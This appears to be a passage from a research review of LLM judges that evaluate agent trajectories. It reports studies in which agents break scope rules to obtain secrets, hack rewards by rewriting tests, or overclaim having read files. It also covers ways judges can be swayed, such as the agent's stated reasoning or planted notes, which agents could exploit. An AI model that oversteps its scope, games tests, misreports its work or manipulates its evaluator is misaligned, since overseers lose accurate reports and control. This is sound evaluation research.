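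### Damaged copies of a good trajectory

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts from a good example and makes one controlled edit, so a judge comparing the two should prefer the original. It defines nine such edits for agent trajectories. Five change the tool calls by altering an argument, dropping a required one, adding a meaningless one, swapping the tool for another, or inserting a call to a tool that does not exist. The other four remove an intermediate step, cut the run off halfway, alter what a tool returned, or repeat steps. Repeating steps makes the worse run longer, which tests whether the judge simply prefers longer runs.

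So far KC has published results only for damaged text answers. In those tests a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the original in 66% of comparisons in Swahili and 84% in Hindi, where guessing would give 50%. It is not yet known how well any judge spots the nine trajectory edits. Not all nine break a rule, either. If a tool returned a wrong value, the agent did nothing wrong, and repeated steps are wasteful but usually permitted. Choosing between two versions is also easier than the usual task, since someone checking a deployed agent has no undamaged copy to compare with.

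Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, also damages good runs but asks for a separate verdict on each one. A scripted agent at a simulated support desk follows a fixed procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so that everything the agent observes afterwards follows from the change. The tools allow improper actions, so a refund goes through even if the agent never checked eligibility, as it would in many real payment systems.

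The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. Four types leave the final reply unchanged: using the wrong tool, looking up an invented product code, skipping the eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount. The other two are stopping early and adding an invented promise to the reply. Qwen2.5-14B judged all the runs under two set-ups.

| Runs flagged | Judge that reads only the request and reply | Judge told to check every step |
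|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Faults that leave the reply unchanged | 109 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Stopping early | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 25 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The judge that reads only the reply appears to have a recall of 55% on the faults that leave the reply unchanged, but it cannot have detected any of them, because it received the same text as in the clean run. Even compared with its 33% false-alarm rate, the 55% looks like modest skill. The gap arises because this judge tends to flag refunds, and the program had planted more of its faults in refund cases. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated a late, non-refundable or misattributed order.

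Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run τ with its own clean parent τ₀. Writing ŷ for the judge's verdict, with 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, paired discrimination is

Δ = average of [ŷ(τ) − ŷ(τ₀)] over all the faults

On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, Δ is 0 for the judge that reads only the reply and +1 for the judge that checks every step. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, but its Δ was about zero. Many studies of LLM judges report recall without a control like Δ, so a judge that flags nearly everything will do well in them.

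A second experiment varied the judge's instructions separately from what it could see. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ on the same faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69. The judge still caught every skipped check and every wrong refund, but it missed most uses of the wrong tool. A judge may therefore fail to use evidence it has because its instructions don't ask it to.

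The invented promises show the opposite weakness. The judge that checked every step caught only 9 of 50, and 8 of those used the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. In one run, the reply ended by claiming that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appeared in the record. The judge checked all six steps, found the procedure correct and cleared the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

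Both models are small by current standards, and the support desk is a single simple environment, so the percentages won't carry over to other judges. The result for identical inputs will carry over, because a judge whose verdict depends only on what it reads cannot distinguish two runs that look the same to it.

### Goals that require breaking the rule

ScopeBench lets the agent choose whether to break a rule, whereas an agent that follows corrupted instructions breaks rules because an experimenter made it do so. Each of the 30 tasks asks for a secret string that lies outside the permitted scope. In one task, the agent has an ordinary account at a help desk and must report a code from a restricted ticket. The scope allows the agent to try to open the ticket, but the attempt will fail. The code becomes readable only if the agent changes who owns the ticket, which the scope forbids, so a compliant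 agent stops after the failed attempt.

Caldwell and colleagues ran each of eight models on each task three times without restrictions and six times with a stated scope, which gave 1,440 restricted runs. The unrestricted runs control for skill, since a weak agent that never finds the secret would otherwise look obedient. In those runs, agents obtained and submitted the secret 12.2% to 81.1% of the time, depending on the model.

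A deterministic check looks for the secret in the agent's submission. Let M be 1 if it is there and 0 if not. M = 1 proves a violation, but M = 0 leaves the question open, so an LLM judge reads those runs and gives a verdict J, which is 1 for a violation. The combined verdict is

Ŷ = M + (1 − M)J

When M is 1, the second term is zero, so a mistaken judge cannot overturn a proven violation. When M is 0, Ŷ is the judge's verdict. The average of M over all runs is a lower bound on the violation rate.

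The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, can make up to 30 tool calls to list, search and open steps in the trajectory. It has a rubric for each task that lists the forbidden actions and exceptions. Its input omits the name of the model being judged and the result of the deterministic check. To report a violation, it must cite the offending call and the clause it breaks.

| Result of the restricted run | Runs | Who or what found the violation |
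|---|---|---|
| Agent submitted the secret | 227 | The deterministic check |
| Agent obtained the secret but did not submit it | 46 | The judge, with the secret in the log as proof |
| Agent crossed the boundary without obtaining the secret | 285 | The judge alone |
| No violation found | 882 | – |

The judge added 331 violations to the 227 that the check had proved. The reliability of those 331 depends on the judge's error rate, which the team measured twice.

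For the first measurement, five people had marked the individual out-of-scope calls in 100 trajectories from a companion study. A trajectory counted as a violation if at least three of the five people had marked a call in it.

| What the five people found | Trajectories | Judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five found a violation | 57 | 57 |
| Three or four found a violation | 17 | 17 |
| One or two found a violation | 15 | 8 |
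| Nobody found a violation | 11 | 1 |

Recall against the majority was 100%. Specificity was only 65.4%, because the judge cleared 17 of the 26 trajectories that the majority considered compliant. But in eight of its nine false positives, one or two people had also seen a violation, and it wrongly flagged only one of the 11 trajectories that everyone cleared. The judge mostly treats doubtful cases as violations, which a cautious client might want and an agent's developer might not. These figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because the team had access to the 100 trajectories while developing the judge and its rubrics.

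In the second measurement, an expert labelled 100 fresh runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 50 of them and cleared the other 50. None had ended with the agent submitting the secret. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the cleared runs. If 72% of flags are right, about 238 of the 331 extra violations are real, and the overall violation rate falls from 39% to about 32%.

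Caldwell and colleagues report recall in this audit as 36 out of 36, but this figure is less certain than it sounds because it is based on a sample of 50 of the 882 cleared runs. Finding no violations in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which would mean some 50 missed violations across the 882 and a recall of around 82%.

The 46 runs in which the agent obtained the secret but did not submit it can be used to test the judge without human labels. Each is certainly a violation because the secret is in the log, and the judge flagged all 46. These violations are fairly blatant, though. The 227 runs in which the agent submitted the secret could have provided a larger test of the same kind, but the team gave the judge only the runs in which the check had found nothing.

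The proof holds only if there is no permitted route to the secret. To check this, the team replays one violating and one compliant run for each task and looks for leaks. This makes an overlooked route unlikely but cannot rule it out. The tasks also offer no honest way to succeed, so agents probably break the rules more often here than in ordinary work. The higher rate is a drawback for estimating how agents behave, but it helps in testing a judge because it supplies plenty of violations.

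### A program as the answer key

When a rule is precise enough for a program to apply, the program's verdicts can serve as the known answers. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 125 rules across 86 office and service tasks. A typical rule forbids emailing someone the task did not authorise, or closing a ticket before its problem is resolved. The program checks the agent's tool calls and the services' own logs against these rules and counts any match as a violation.

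The team then tested whether a single call to an LLM judge could replace the program. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript, including every tool call, and the program's source code. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the program found 27 safety violations, and the judge missed 12 of them. Across all 14 models in the study, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations, or 39%.

The judge does not seem to have missed violations for lack of information. When the team added the complete service logs to its input, the judge still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. Ye and colleagues conclude that the program does better because it carries out the comparison, whereas the judge reads the rule but fails to apply it reliably over a long record. Sometimes the judge explained away the agent's behaviour. The missed cases included irreversible actions that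 the agent took before it had confirmation, the same kind of fault as in the kettle case.

One objection to this comparison is that the program's verdicts served as the ground truth. The program's recall is therefore 100% by construction, and the judge can at best match it. If the judge had noticed a violation that no rule covered, the comparison would have counted it as a false alarm.

In reply, the team had two doctoral students independently review all 27 cases that the program had flagged and the judge had missed. Of these, 12 were safety violations and 15 were failures to recover from a tool error. The students also reviewed 100 cases on which the program and the judge had agreed. They saw all the evidence but not which system had flagged what. Their final verdicts agreed with the program on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 tool-error cases.

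This settles the narrow question, since the 12 missed violations were real, but it provides little evidence about violations that the program itself missed. The two systems disagreed in the same direction in all 27 disputed cases, and only cases on which they agreed could reveal violations that both missed. The students found a problem in two of the 50 cases that both systems had cleared. If 4% of 2,000 runs contained such a problem, neither system would have recorded about 80 problems, compared with the 145 that the program recorded. Fifty cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they are enough to doubt that the program found nearly everything.

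The judge in Claw-Eval missed about two violations in five, while nobody found any that the ScopeBench judge missed. The ScopeBench judge was a newer model, could search the log, had a list of forbidden actions for each task and answered only one question. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study varied them one at a time. Whatever the reason, it is better to use a program to check rules that a program can decide.

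### When the record lacks the deciding fact

A trajectory may lack the fact that decides the verdict, as with the shared shop account. Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy around such cases. In one, a user asks an office assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. The file list doesn't show this restriction, and the assistant shares all three files.

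The benchmark has 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones. Wu and Gong ran five models on all of them and had people review the 600 runs. They also compared two automatic checkers. One searched the visible content for signs such as sums of money or the word "salary". Of the actions it blocked, 96% were violations, but it caught only 40% of all violations. The other had access to a database of who each contact was and who could see each document. It was 93% accurate, with five false positives, and missed 37 of the 304 violations.

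To see how much the second checker depended on the database, Wu and Gong deleted parts of the database at random and reran the checker on the designed violations. Recall fell from 100% with the full database to 52% on average with half of the contacts and documents, and to 20% with none. Deleting only the attribute that records whether a person or document is internal or external cut recall to 40%. They did not test an LLM judge, but their argument applies to any judge. A violation that depends on an unrecorded fact can look exactly like a compliant run, so recall cannot reliably exceed the share of violations whose deciding facts are available.

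The human review also revealed a weakness in known-answer tests that label runs by the design of the case, because the agent does not always behave as the designer expected. The agent avoided the violation in 14 of the 300 runs on risky cases and committed one in 18 of the 300 runs on safe cases. Without the review, these runs, about 5% of the total, would have been mislabelled.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM with a system that has more evidence about reward hacking in benchmarks. The system records which files the agent could reach, what entered the scoring step and where the score came from. The researchers assembled 144 runs whose type they knew: 34 reference solutions on safe tasks, 50 honest runs on exploitable tasks, and 60 replays of known exploits. With the extra records, the system reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of them (96%).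 An LLM that had only the task, the trajectory and the final result was right 36% of the time.

The contrast probably exaggerates the value of the records. If the LLM judged the same 144 runs, answering "no exploit" every time would have been right for 84 of them, or 58%. Missing evidence can reduce a judge to guessing, but it does not by itself push accuracy well below that of a fixed answer, so something in the model's approach or in the scoring must have contributed. Zheng and colleagues also picked tasks on which a verdict required evidence from the run, and their full system adds fixed rules and six specialised LLM auditors as well as the records. The experiment supports the claim that trajectories can omit decisive facts, but it doesn't show how often they do.

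This is compatible with the result from Ye and colleagues, where extra logs made no difference, because the judge there had already seen every tool call and the logs mostly repeated information it already had. More evidence should help only when it adds a fact the judge lacks.

### Judges that can investigate

If the facts exist somewhere, a judge that is itself an agent could find them by searching the log, opening the files that the first agent produced or querying the database it worked on. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Zhuge and colleagues in which a judge that inspected intermediate work outperformed an ordinary LLM judge.

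The known-answer experiments offer only indirect evidence on this. Caldwell and colleagues' judge could search the trajectory but not the environment behind it. They report no version of the same judge without tools, so its high recall cannot be attributed to its ability to search. The misses in Claw-Eval suggest that a judge might gain more from running a program over the log than from reading more of it, but the team did not test a judge that could run one.

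The kind of access a judge has determines which errors it can correct. Searching the log helps when the relevant step is one of hundreds. Access to company records would help with the onboarding folder, if someone had recorded who may see the file. But the judge usually checks the records after the run is over. By then, a contact who was active when the agent sent an email may have left, or the agent itself may have changed the record. Logging these facts at the time of each action is safer than querying them later.

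In the kettle case, an investigating judge could find out whether the person writing had placed the order, but no query would settle whether "Thursday is fine" counts as explicit confirmation.

### Planted and unprompted violations

A judge that catches planted violations may do worse on those that agents commit unprompted. Software testers have the same worry about artificial defects, and Mohammadi tested it on a small scale with agents. Qwen2.5-14B acted as the agent in 60 episodes at the simulated support desk, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them. In all 13 the agent had stopped early, which was also one of the six planted types. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13 early stops, compared with 44 of the 50 planted ones in Mohammadi's rerun.

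The judge's recall fell from 88% on planted faults to 46% on unprompted ones because the planted version replaced the final reply with a holding message, which made the fault easy to spot. In the seven unprompted cases that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote an answer that read like a resolution, a kind of fault the injector never produces. There were only thirteen unprompted cases, from two of the six scenarios, and the agent and the judge were the same model. Still, the drop is a good reason not to treat recall on planted faults as an estimate of recall in use.

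Planted faults differ from natural ones in other ways too. Each of Mohammadi's faults changes one step of an otherwise perfect run, whereas real agents often make several connected mistakes. The mix is also artificial, because the experimenter makes each type a sixth of the faults, while the agent in the 60 episodes produced only one type that the checker could detect. ScopeBench avoids part of this problem because its agents commit the violations themselves, though under unusual pressure and in a single field of work. Evidence about defects that arise in a live product has to come from deployed agents.

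Known-answer tests also favour clear violations, because the experimenter must be certain of each answer in advance. More realistic faults would not remove this restriction. An experimenter could plant a run in which the shop's agent changes the order before the customer replies, but could not plant the "Thursday is fine" case, because its correct verdict is disputed.

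## Experiments that vary the presentation while the conduct stays the same

An experiment can expose a mistake even in a case with no agreed answer. Suppose an LLM judge clears the kettle agent but flags it when the same record has extra blank lines. One of the two verdicts must be wrong, whatever "explicit confirmation" means. Researchers can therefore hold the agent's conduct fixed, change something that should not matter, and count the verdicts that change. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing.

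Some verdicts will change anyway, because LLM judges vary between runs. If a new layout changes 12 of 100 verdicts, six in each direction, noise may be the only cause. If 11 of the 12 go from "violation" to "no violation", the layout has probably made the judge more lenient. Bias means a systematic shift of this kind. Write τ for the original record, τ′ for the altered one and J for the verdict, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

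shift = average of [J(τ′) − J(τ)]

The shift is 0 when the changes split evenly and −0.10 when 11 of the 12 go towards "no violation".

A judge is manipulable if the agent it judges controls the feature that shifts the verdict. An agent cannot normally choose the order in which an evaluator presents two runs, but it does choose the length of its messages and how it describes its work. The agent need not intend to influence the judge. If developers train it on the judge's approval, training will reinforce whatever habits the judge rewards.

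These experiments do not measure accuracy, since a judge that passes every run never changes its verdict, even if some runs violate the specification. They also assume that the altered feature is irrelevant to the verdict, which may be wrong. A longer reply, for instance, may be more complete.

### Order, length and layout

The order in which a judge sees two pieces of work can change which one it prefers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of written answers, showing each pair in both orders. The judge picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of cases overall, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2. Noise alone could hardly produce the overall rate, because if a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently, the chance of two different winners is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%.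 Overall, the judges chose whichever answer came first about 78% of the time.

The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, although this also discards any real preference on those pairs. Judging one trajectory at a time avoids the order effect.

The evidence on length is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked answers to doctors' questions, and an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in simulated complaint handling, where longer replies scored lower, especially on how the agent treated the customer. Neither study altered the length itself, so both results may partly reflect real quality, since extra detail can help a doctor and long messages can irritate someone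 with a complaint. BabelJudge's edit that repeats steps would test the effect of length more directly for trajectories, but KC has not yet published those results.

Evaluators can test their own judges for such effects with an open-source kit from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The kit, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), generates altered copies of a sample of texts. Some alterations, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content, should leave the score unchanged, while others should reverse it. The kit also submits identical texts repeatedly to measure how much the judge's scores vary between runs.

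Dev and colleagues released the kit in February 2026 and tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the text | Student essays, scored 1–6 | HarmBench (harmful content, yes or no) | FORTRESS (security risks, yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
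| Layout (three kinds) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changing the layout disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does, except on FORTRESS. The top row gives reason for more caution, because the judges rarely gave the essays the expected score even when nothing had changed. Their low figures for layout on the essays therefore do not show that changing it did any harm. Only HarmBench shows a clear drop for layout, and on FORTRESS paraphrasing did the most damage. Each test also used only about ten texts.

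The kit can also edit agent transcripts. The team edited 16 transcripts to violate the judge's rubric and 16 to satisfy it, and a person corrected the edits. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one compliant transcript, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and wrongly flagged four. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. A team that ran the kit on a few hundred of its own transcripts would learn much more.

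### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own or its model family's work more favourably than other judges do. The comparison with other judges is needed because a model that ranks its own work first may be right. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first.

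Awuni and colleagues show how far the obvious measure can mislead. Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge family j gives to candidate family c, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the others:

P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other candidates c

For Qwen 2.5 this is 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160, and for Yi 1.5 it is 0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004. Qwen looks biased and Yi looks fair. However, Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the panel and Yi the weakest, so an unbiased Qwen judge would also have favoured Qwen. The team therefore kept the candidate fixed and varied the judge:

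P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges j

The other judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 and Yi's 0.421, so both families now show the same preference of 0.076. Llama 3.1's preference was 0.034 and Gemma 2's was 0.084. No model judged its own answers, so these figures measure preference for other models in the same family.

The measure relies on the other judges being a fair guide to quality. To check this, the team asked three researchers to label 400 pairs without knowing who had written the answers, and excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. On the pairs where the other two agreed, adjusting for their label did not reduce the family effect. They agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so some differences in quality may remain unaccounted for, but the check makes it unlikely that quality explains most of the effect.

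Ng and colleagues used a similar comparison on work that is closer to an agent's. Seven models handled complaints from simulated customers, and four models scored the conversations for fairness. Because some judges score more generously than others, the team standardised each judge's scores. With z_ij for judge j's standardised score on conversation i, the judge's preference is

d_ij = z_ij − average of z_ik over the three other judges k

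All four judges favoured their own model over every other. The advantage was 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Ng and colleagues describe this as a preference for the judge's own family, but that description fits GPT-5 poorly, because GPT-5 showed no significant preference for GPT-4o and scored GPT-4o mini lower than the other judges did.

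These preferences barely affected the ranking. All four judges put GPT-5 first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro second, Qwen3-32B third and GPT-4o fourth, and disagreed only on fifth and sixth place. Ye and colleagues also found that changing the judge's model family did not change Claw-Eval's ranking. Pass/fail results would be more sensitive to the choice of judge. Qwen3-32B's average score as an agent was 3.14 out of 5 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4.25 from itself, so with a pass mark of 4 it would fail under the first judge and pass under the second. Most of that gap comes from Qwen3-32B being a more lenient judge, since it scored the other agents higher as well.

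Ansari and colleagues found much larger preferences. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. If r_k is the rank that judge k gives to an answer by model j, the bias is

D = (average of r_k over the seven other judges) − r_j

A positive D means the model placed its own answer closer to first than the others did. D was positive for all eight judges and averaged 1.22 places. The table shows four of the judges.

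| Judge | Places gained by its own answers | Difference in score, on a 0–5 scale | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

The columns differ because they measure different things. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did but ranked them much higher, as one would expect from a judge that is strict with all answers. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers below most of the other models' answers, but not as low as the other judges ranked them.

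The gain in places also has limits as a measure. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its gain of 0.97 looks moderate but is close to the maximum possible, about 1.0. Noise can also look like self-preference in weak models. A judge that ranked answers at random would, on average, place its own in the middle, which is higher than poor answers deserve. This may explain some of the gain for the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. It cannot explain the results for Opus and Terra, because noise would lower the rank of strong answers.

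The same eight models also judged 200 simulated consultations, where the average gain was only 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of each conversation they saw. Doctors had not finished reviewing the material, so a model that disagreed with the panel about its own work may sometimes have been right.

### Whether hiding the author helps

Hiding who did the work, the obvious precaution, did not help in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking of 200 questions with the models' names showing, the average gain was 1.15 places, compared with 1.24 when the names were hidden. Removing the scoring criteria did not help either.

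Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To remove writing style from the material, they asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, each one sentence long. The models never wrote the stories. Each model made 30 such selections and then scored all 300 selections, without labels, from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A statistical model accounted for how strict each judge was and how good each selection was.

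Models scored their own selections 0.18 points higher than expected when all ten judges were included. But two of the judges had given nearly everything the same few scores. Such a judge looks as if it favours its own selections whenever other judges consider them weak. Without those two, the average preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

The team then tested labels directly. For each judge, they paired its own selections with selections by other models that it had scored about equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges scored selections higher when they were labelled "own" and lower when they were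 labelled "other".

| | Chae and colleagues | Ansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Choices from a fixed list of sentences | Full written answers |
| Judge's task | Score one selection at a time | Rank eight answers together |
| Label | "Your own" or "another language model" | The models' names |
| Preference with identity hidden | None on average | 1.24 places |
| Effect of the label | 0.43 points higher for "own" than for "other" | 0.09 places less self-preference |

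The two results are compatible if judges respond separately to familiar writing and to a statement of authorship. Chae and colleagues removed the writing, and with it most of what a judge could find familiar. Each model's choices still followed a pattern, and a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but a judge might not notice the pattern. The medical study hid the names but left each model's wording, formatting and taste visible.

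Awuni and colleagues provide some evidence that familiarity contributes to the preference. They measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, and found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token (roughly, per word) to answers from their own family as to other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, since the answers a judge finds predictable might also be the ones it rates highly for other reasons.

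The labels also differed in how clearly they identified the judge as the author. "Your own selection" does so explicitly, but a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol does so only if the model recognises the name as its own. Neither team tested whether this difference matters.

Blind judging may not have removed self-preference in every judge. In a further analysis that let the preference differ between judges, Chae and colleagues again found no significant average preference, but the judges varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality scored. Some judges may therefore have favoured their own selections by half a point while others marked theirs down.

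Agent trajectories fall between the two kinds of material. A list of tool calls has little style, but an agent's messages and stated reasoning have a lot, so hiding the agent's name probably does less to prevent bias in a judge that also reads the messages and reasoning. The label effect matters most in systems that ask a model to review "your previous work". Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect in research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

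### What the agent and others say about the run

A trajectory usually includes the agent's own account of what it did, and may include the user's approval. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) examines how judges handle such material in 517 synthetic coding conversations. About half contain reward hacking, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes.

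The judges assessed both single conversations and groups of up to ten, where they could compare suspicious work with honest work. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored a macro-F1 of 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. Answering "reward hacking" every time would have scored about 34% on single conversations, so even the best judge had limited skill without other conversations for comparison.

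The team then read 34 random cases per model to see where the judge's reasoning had gone wrong. In some misses, the user had accepted the work without noticing the hack, and the judge treated that acceptance as proof that nothing was wrong. In others, the agent had disclosed a shortcut, and the judge took the disclosure as a sign of good faith.

Both kinds of evidence are sometimes relevant. A customer's agreement decides the kettle case, but a judge that counted the thanks at step 6 as consent would make the mistake that Deshpande and colleagues describe. An agent's admission that it took a shortcut is relevant to a rule about honesty but not to a rule that forbids the shortcut. The team did not rerun the judges with the user's acceptance or the agent's admission removed, so their reading suggests a cause but cannot show how many misses it produced.

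Controlled experiments are more informative, though their results disagree. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing an agent's stated reasoning, while keeping its actions and observations the same, led judges to pass many failed runs. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly showed or withheld the agent's closing message when three judges assessed software patches. Seeing the message did not make the judges accept more patches that failed their tests.

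One possible reason is that a patch contains nearly everything a judge needs, so the agent's message adds little. A judge of web browsing has to reconstruct events from screenshots and may rely on the agent's reasoning to fill the gaps. Li also found that judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, perhaps because the code itself looked more convincing.

Other people's opinions can mislead a judge even when it can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and open files. Each judge assessed a run three times, and the majority result became its verdict. The judge then repeated the process with one added note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. Automatic tests determined which verdicts were correct.

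Across five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied but still failed the run. Even a remark whose writer admitted only skimming the run overturned about 10% of correct verdicts, though some of those verdicts would probably have changed without it.

In 67–75% of these errors by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion, and then reversed it to match the note. These percentages are approximate because three language models, including one of the two judges, classified the errors. Reversals were slightly more common in longer investigations. This may be because harder cases take longer, but the result gives no evidence that telling a judge to look harder would help.

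In the note, telling the main judge that a run contained a fault influenced it much more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" had a larger effect than "might". An evaluator who wants a second look at a suspicious run should therefore ask whether it contains a fault, without mentioning any earlier verdict. Agents can exploit the same weakness to some extent, because the note still had about half its effect when it appeared among the agent's own messages.

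### What the defences leave

Withholding the author's identity takes almost no effort and removes the effect of labels, but familiar writing can still influence the evaluator. Another model could rewrite all messages in a uniform style, as Chae and colleagues did with their research proposals, but a rewritten message is poor evidence when the verdict depends on the original wording. The evaluator also cannot always remove messages. The kettle conversation, for example, has to stay in the record because it contains the disputed confirmation.

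Many evaluators require the judge to cite evidence for its verdict. Brown and colleagues tested this and three other defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also counted how often the note corrected a wrong verdict. The last column below combines the two rates for a judge that would judge 80 of 100 runs correctly without the note.

| Defence | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right out of 100 |
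|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 72 |
| A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 78 |
| Written guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 76 |
| A second pass that overturns unsupported "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 73 |
| Citing a specific piece of evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 71 |

By this calculation, requiring citations does slightly worse than no defence, because it prevents few harmful reversals but many useful corrections. This would make sense if the judge already has the right evidence and then overrides it. The warning did best, but the team wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other influences. Leaving out the note would give 80.

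Citations are still useful because they let a person check a flag quickly. Their effect depends on which verdicts require them. If the judge must cite a recorded action to report a violation, it will make fewer unsupported accusations but may overlook unfulfilled obligations, which leave no action to cite. The rule also doesn't require any evidence for clearing a run. ScopeBench's judge had to follow such a rule, and an expert still rejected 14 of 50 flags.

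If the judge must instead cite evidence of success, as in the test by Brown and colleagues, it will reject some runs that succeeded. For example, if an agent sends a correct refund through a tool that returns no receipt, a strict judge will mark the refund as unverified and fail the run. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A bank might prefer to review the extra failures by hand, while a developer who trains on approved runs would lose good examples.

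Checking the agent's claims against an independent log deals with false accounts more directly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that review collections of files. A program records which files' contents reached the agent. An LLM judge compares this list with the agent's final report and records an overclaim if the agent says it read files in full but never opened at least one of them, and gives no qualification that excuses the gap.

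The judge in that study does not see the rest of the transcript, so the agent's reasoning along the way cannot sway it. It still has to decide what the report claims and whether a caveat is good enough, and wording can influence both decisions. The log can show that a file's contents reached the agent but not that the agent took them into account. Many claims, such as "the customer agreed", have no log to check against.

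Mixed panels address self-preference. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's make-up can decide close contests. When one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of results differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family. Family preference did not account for all of these differences. A panel made up only of Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mainly because Gemma so often chose whichever answer came first.

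Balancing the panel across four families reduces judges' preference for their own family but does not remove it. When one judge in four comes from a candidate's own family, the gains of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points shrink to about 0.9 to 2.1. These gains largely cancel out if every candidate has a judge from its own family on the panel, but a candidate from a fifth family would gain nothing. An evaluator checking one agent against a rule can instead choose judges from other families.

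A panel of judges cannot correct errors that its members share. All four judges in the experiment by Brown and colleagues were swayed by the false note. The three best judges in the study by Deshpande and colleagues agreed with each other on 90.9% of cases, but even the best of them missed many hacks, so a majority vote would have repeated most of their mistakes. Dev and colleagues tested panels on the edited agent transcripts, and their best panel of three was 90.6% accurate, the same as the best single judge.

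## Experiments on the wording and structure of rubrics

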